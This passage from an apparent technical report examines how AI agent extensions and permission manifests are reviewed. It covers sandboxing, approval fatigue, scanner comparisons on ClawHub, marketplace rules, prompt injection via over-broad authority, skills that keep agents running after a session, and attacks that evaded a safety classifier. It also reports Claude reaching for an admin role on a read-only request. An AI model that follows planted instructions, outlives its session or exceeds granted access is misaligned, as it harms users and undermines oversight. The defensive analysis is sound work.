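Model Context Protocol reports that developers who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

An operator can't tell an honest declaration from a dishonest one by reading it, but a container gives the same protection in both cases. The container also works when the author was honest but mistaken, or when the model has obeyed an instruction planted in a web page. In AgentBound's test with the stolen key, the server failed because the key wasn't in the container, and this didn't depend on an accurate account of the server's intentions. For an agent that edits a disposable copy of one project, without credentials or network access, an author's declaration adds very little.

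Most useful agents need more than that, so somebody has to set a policy for which folders, addresses and credentials go into the sandbox. GitHub's *AI Engines (aka Coding Agents)* explains that in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the firewall permits only the hosts that the workflow's author lists under `network.allowed`. The sandbox therefore enforces a policy that the author declared.

An operator could write the policy without the author's help by running the extension, seeing what the sandbox blocks and allowing whatever seems reasonable. This takes time and misses operations that the extension needs only occasionally. A model can draft a policy from the code, as in AgentBound, but the draft needs checking. The author usually knows best what the extension needs. An operator can treat the author's list as a proposal, cut it down and have the sandbox enforce the result, without having to trust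 the author.

However, enforcing the list adds no restriction if A(d) contains every operation in P, because P ∩ A(d) is then P. A sandbox that correctly applied version B would let the agent use all 40 tools in all 25 repositories, and its logs would show no violations.

Many sandboxes can't enforce even version A, because its limits are too fine-grained. Suppose the operator runs the issue summariser in a container that can contact only GitHub, and supplies a classic token with the `repo` scope. Because the traffic is encrypted, the firewall can't distinguish a request to list the website's issues from one to delete a file in the payroll repository. Nor would it have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which the agent published the stolen data on GitHub. To enforce version A, the operator needs a gateway that checks each tool call and its arguments, or a token that can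 only read issues in the website repository.

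## What human and model reviewers can be relied on to find

Version C permits far more than its purpose needs, and enforcing it would not make it narrower. A semantic reviewer has to notice the excess beforehand.

### Reviewing version C

Suppose a developer submits version C to their company's security team, along with the agent's code. A reviewer could take these steps:

1. Read the purpose and write down what it requires before looking at the lists. Here it requires reading issues in one repository, and no writing.
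2. List the footprint. Version C permits 1,000 tool-repository pairs, and the purpose needs two of them. The other 998 come from 16 tools that write, 22 more that read, and 24 extra repositories.
3. Compare the declaration with the code and the agent's instructions. Here the code calls only `list_issues` and `issue_read`, so version C is over-declared.
4. Ask for the reason behind each excess. Three questions cover all 998 pairs: why the agent needs the writing tools, the other reading tools and the other repositories. The developer might answer that a later release will close duplicate issues. That would justify one writing tool when the release is ready, but not 16 now.
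5. Look at combinations. If the website repository is public, strangers can write its issues. The payroll repository is private, and a pull request can publish text. Version C therefore has the whole "lethal trifecta" in one manifest, while version A has only the strangers' text.
6. Decide, and record the decision. The record should contain the reviewer's name, the date, the evidence, any excess the reviewer accepted, and a hash of the files, so that nobody can apply the approval to a different version.
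7. Review again when the declaration, code, instructions, dependencies or deployment change.

Software can do some of this work alone, but several steps need a person:

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that the field contains text | Judge whether it describes a job the organisation wants done |
| Footprint | Calculate it | Nothing, if the software interprets the fields correctly |
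| Code and instructions | Find many of the mismatches | Read what the analysis could not resolve |
| Reasons | List the excess entries | Judge the developer's answers |
| Combinations | Detect them from labels | Say which data is sensitive and who can write to what |
| Decision | Store the hash and the date | Accept the risk, require changes or refuse |
| Repeat review | Detect edits and new versions | Judge any new authority |

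The person who decides needs to know the deployment and have the authority to accept a risk. A security engineer may not know that example-org/contracts holds unsigned deals, and the owner of that repository may never have heard of the agent. When two sufficient grants expose different things, as in the BigQuery example, whoever would bear the loss should choose between them. A marketplace's reviewer is less able to judge the risk than a company's reviewer, because they don't know what else each user has installed or which data that user cares about.

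### What a user's click can catch

Most declarations never get a review like this. A user looks at the permission screen and clicks through it, usually to get on with something else.

Android is a well-studied example. In 2011, a user who pressed "Download" saw a page listing the app's permissions and could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online, and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them install an app. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know the permission lists existed.

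The online survey also showed each person three permission warnings, drawn at random from 11, and asked what each would let an app do. Only 3% answered all three correctly. That standard is demanding because some of the wrong answers tested fine distinctions, such as reading a calendar versus editing it. In the laboratory, 24% of participants showed competent but imperfect understanding.

A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues thought this attentive minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews.

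That hope looks weaker for agent skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined 65,175 skills listed in June 2026 on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. Only 1.7% had a comment, and 78% had neither a comment nor a star. By then the registry had also stopped displaying comment text, so a careful user's warning there would not have reached anyone.

Coding agents ask for approval while they work. Each prompt covers a single action, so it is easier to understand than a list of permissions, but a user may see hundreds in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, although most of the commands are probably harmless.

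Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of how carefully people read permission prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a model that checks each tool call in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

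Anthropic published these results to justify a new default in its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own files might be more careful. The 89% also doesn't account for false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

Other data from Anthropic provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

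62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about the approach rather than the risk, but people seem more willing to read one proposal for a whole job than a long series of commands. A manifest is more like a plan in this respect, which is a reason to put the real decision there and ask for fewer approvals later.

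### Reviewers who read the files

An expert who reviews an extension before its release can open every file, question the developer and require changes, so one careful decision protects everyone who installs the extension.

Even trained people can look in the wrong place, though. Wen and colleagues ran their classroom activity in two cybersecurity courses with 22 students in total. Each student reviewed three skills, all with harmless helper scripts:

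| Skill | Where the risk was | A change that would keep the skill useful |
|---|---|---|
| Saves assignment reminders | It adds them to its own SKILL.md, where they can act as instructions in later sessions | Save them in another file |
| Reduces confirmations during routine maintenance | `always: true`, plus an instruction to treat related actions as approved | List every action that needs no consent |
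| Keeps a to-do list active | `persistence: true` keeps the agent running after the session | Make it optional, with an end date |

Using a worksheet, the students identified the skill's parts and purpose, found what it authorized the agent to do, explained how this could cause harm, and recommended approving it, requiring changes or rejecting it. They then ran a scanner and revised their recommendation. Unlike Android users in 2011, who could only accept or cancel, the students could require changes, which was important because all three skills were useful and repairable.

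The students knew how to review code, but when they found nothing wrong in a script, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. Eleven students answered surveys before and after the activity. Before it, only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions, and seven said they would rely on signs of other people's judgement, such as the software's source or earlier reviews. Yet they rated their ability to decide what should happen before installation at an average of 3.3 out of 5, the highest of the four abilities in the survey. Afterwards that average rose to 4.4, and six of the 11 said a reviewer has to check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs.

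These ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy. Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets, so they do not know how many students would have installed a risky skill. The scanner also reported exactly one relevant finding for each skill. The students therefore had no practice in dismissing a false alarm or doubting a clean result, and some just repeated the scanner's findings. The scanner did help others, including one student who had not realised that `persistence: true` would keep the agent running in the background.

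Experienced reviewers make mistakes too. One human reviewer checking skills for Pandey and colleagues reported that a skill was collecting a device fingerprint, but the supposed fingerprint was a random identifier generated on the user's machine. Another objected to a script that gave itself an administrative session, although the script already had those privileges. The lead reviewer rejected both claims after rechecking the files. In the same project, software can usually make a verdict more severe by itself, but a person has to confirm any change to a milder one, because a milder verdict could hide a real threat.

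None of these studies measured how often experts overlook an excessive permission. Doing so would require a set of correct answers, which researchers usually get from experts.

### Three scanners on one registry

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each, in *ClawHub Security Signals*. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser searches for suspicious patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, relies partly on a language model to judge the skill's instructions and declared capabilities. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, and others for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

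| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged by no other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 1,821 (35%) |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% | 805 (18%) |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 26,527 (81%) |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry should not let one scanner decide what to allow.

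The conclusion is reasonable, but the overlap figures exaggerate the disagreement because SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that the static analyser did, their overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them, compared with the 49% expected by chance. VirusTotal and the static analyser disagree more clearly, since they flag similar numbers of skills but have only 586 in common, or 6.5% of their combined total.

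Much of the disagreement comes from what each scanner examines. VirusTotal's antivirus engines look for malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive authority and poor disclosure. On ClawHub, another language model reads the scanners' results and other records, then gives each skill a verdict. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the skills the model labeled "suspicious" but only 7% of the 206 it labeled "malicious". VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious group. These verdicts can't show which scanner is right, because the model saw the scanners' results before deciding.

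Xiong and Zhang used human judgement instead. Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' output, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills:

| Scanner | Share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Share of the reviewers' flags that it found |
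|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. The language model found about 65 of these, and all three scanners together found about 70. A registry that ran all three would have missed about a third of the skills that deserved a flag, and about 43% of the skills it flagged would have been false alarms. The other two scanners added little to the language model on this measure, although they may still help detect malware.

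The pool is small and excludes newer and recently updated skills, because Xiong and Zhang could include a skill only if its latest version exactly matched an archive from March 2026. The percentages may therefore not hold for the rest of the registry. *Context Matters* (2026), another comparison of marketplace scanners, treats the scanners' results as alerts rather than labels because the field has no reliable set of known malicious skills.

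Model reviewers can give different verdicts when the question is worded differently, as Shi and colleagues found when they reversed the direction of a prompt. Attackers can also search for methods that a reviewer misses. The safety company Apollo Research tested the auto mode classifier by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

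### Honest extensions with too much authority

A reviewer who asks only whether version C is malicious will probably approve it, because its developer is honest, its stated purpose is accurate and its code only reads issues. But a stranger could exploit its unused authority through prompt injection. Pandey and colleagues found 1,306 skills like it, with a benign verdict but high or critical exposure.

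Koc and colleagues describe a skill that controls Roku television devices. A known OpenClaw maintainer published it, and it does what it is supposed to do. But it also accepts commands through Telegram without clear access control, and its documentation does not properly disclose this. Someone looking for dishonest authors would have little reason to worry about this skill, even though a stranger might be able to send it commands.

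The question reviewers were asked may also explain an apparent conflict between two of the studies. Pandey and colleagues' reviewers found no missed threats in 140 skills with benign verdicts. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers thought that 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag. The studies used different scanners and samples, but the first group of reviewers was also looking for malicious intent, while the second was looking for anything that warranted human review.

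A review that asks only about authority will flag many acceptable skills. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one privileged capability, such as running shell commands or using the network, in 85% of the skills whose text they could read. SkillSpector's most common warning, which concerns least privilege, appears on 9,641 skills, and almost half of them have a "clean" verdict. One clean skill uses a desktop application's login session to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the skill openly describes what it does, and the access suits its purpose.

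Reviewers can more usefully ask which capabilities the stated purpose does not explain, and models can sometimes answer that question. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier blocked the action because the role did not match the request. However, the request was unusually clear, and one success reported by a vendor does not show how often its classifier misses such mismatches.

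### What marketplaces check today

Official directories already review some declarations by hand or with software. OpenAI requires plugin developers to set the read-only, destructive and open-world hints correctly. It may reject a plugin if a tool's description leaves its behaviour unclear, and it lists wrong or missing labels as a common reason for rejection.

A developer posted part of one rejection on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*. OpenAI asked the developer to set every annotation to true or false rather than null, match the values to the tool's behaviour, and justify each one. A schema can enforce the first requirement, but someone has to run the tool or read its code to check whether a value is correct. A written justification gives that person a claim to test. The developer was unsure whether the rule covered the hint for repeatable calls, which OpenAI's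 documentation lists as optional.

Anthropic has a similar rule for connectors, its name for MCP servers in its directory. Every tool must have a title and the read-only or destructive hint, whichever applies. Anthropic (2026) reviews submissions under its directory policy when they arrive and afterwards. These checks give client software a better reason to trust the hints. But they test whether labels are accurate, so a server with 40 correctly labelled tools would pass even if its users needed only two.

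A user can also add a connector from outside the directory. Anthropic tells users to check these connectors' permissions carefully and to use only servers from organisations they trust, so the user again decides whether to approve the connector.

Accounts disagree about ClawHub's review process. Koc and colleagues describe an automated gate that scans and evaluates a skill before publication, with digital signatures planned. Pandey and colleagues found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of mandatory review before publication.

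Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, argues that every marketplace should meet a common standard. He imagines a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier reports that the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment, and nobody can establish what it accessed or whether its publisher had changed it. Bouzoukas would require marketplaces to:

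- verify publishers and track versions
- disclose in plain language what each extension can access, and grant only necessary permissions by default
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what ran and what it changed
- be able to disable an extension quickly
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify affected users

Marketplaces would also publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long it typically takes to disable or remove a bad one. Bouzoukas wants consumer-protection agencies and public buyers to demand the supporting records, because a marketplace can manipulate figures more easily than logs.

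Several of these duties don't depend on predicting which extensions are dangerous, which helps because the scanners miss so much. OpenAI already verifies the identity of plugin publishers and rejects submissions under unverified names. The duty to keep a history is harder to meet. Bouzoukas expects marketplaces to use their own records to show what an extension changed, but a skill is often a folder that the user copies to their own machine. Only the client can record or stop what happens there, so the standard would have to cover agent makers as well as marketplaces.

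Full disclosure doesn't make an extension's permissions narrow either. Version C lists everything it permits, so it would count towards a marketplace's coverage figure. It would breach the duty to grant only necessary permissions, but to establish that, someone would have to work out which permissions are necessary.

### Whether review can keep up with publication

One objection to expert review is that there are too many extensions. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, a net gain of about 350 a day. If an expert needed half an hour for each, the new listings alone would occupy about 22 people full time. Updates would add to the work, since 41% of the listings have more than one version.

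Models can easily keep up with new listings. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) used a model to read the instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes, with a median of 5.3 seconds per skill. At that rate, a model could read a day's new ClawHub listings in about 12 minutes and the whole registry in less than two days. The study had to leave out 34 skills because their instructions were too long, so a marketplace should not count unread skills as clean. Xiong and Zhang recommend a separate queue for anything a scanner could not evaluate.

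Experts need a narrower filter than privileged capabilities, because 85% of skills have at least one. Filtering by combinations of capabilities would leave them fewer skills to review. Of the 6,309 skills that Pandey and colleagues scanned, 397 had access to both credentials and the network, and 628 had the lethal trifecta. If a tenth of ClawHub's new listings had the trifecta, experts would have about 35 to read a day, enough work for two or three people. The estimate is rough because Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and a model assigned the capabilities.

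A marketplace could also review popular skills first. The most downloaded tenth of skills on ClawHub, about 6,500, account for 47% of all downloads. However, many people have already installed a skill by the time it is popular.

Reviewing changes rather than whole extensions saves even more work. When a developer updates an approved extension, software can test whether the new footprint lies within the approved one. If the new manifest adds `delete_file`, the reviewer can ask only about that entry. OpenAI does something similar for open iframing, which concerns embedding other web pages. According to its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, once OpenAI has approved an app for open iframing, later versions no longer return to the sensitive review path for that reason alone.

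Changes outside the manifest are harder to sort. An author can change "ask before deleting" to "delete" in a skill's instructions without touching its permissions or scripts, so any edit to the instructions should trigger at least a new model review, which takes only seconds. The hash in the review record will not detect changes in unpinned dependencies, so a marketplace can either require authors to pin them or put an expiry date on its approvals.

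Triage will also miss any skill whose risk does not show up in the signals it uses. A marketplace can estimate how often this happens by having experts read a random sample of the skills it did not prioritise. Pandey and colleagues found no threats in a sample of 140, which gave them 95% confidence that the miss rate was below about 2.1%. In a registry of 60,000 benign-looking skills, that could still leave more than 1,200 threats. To estimate how many skills like version C get through, reviewers would have to compare each skill's authority with its purpose, not just look for malicious intent.
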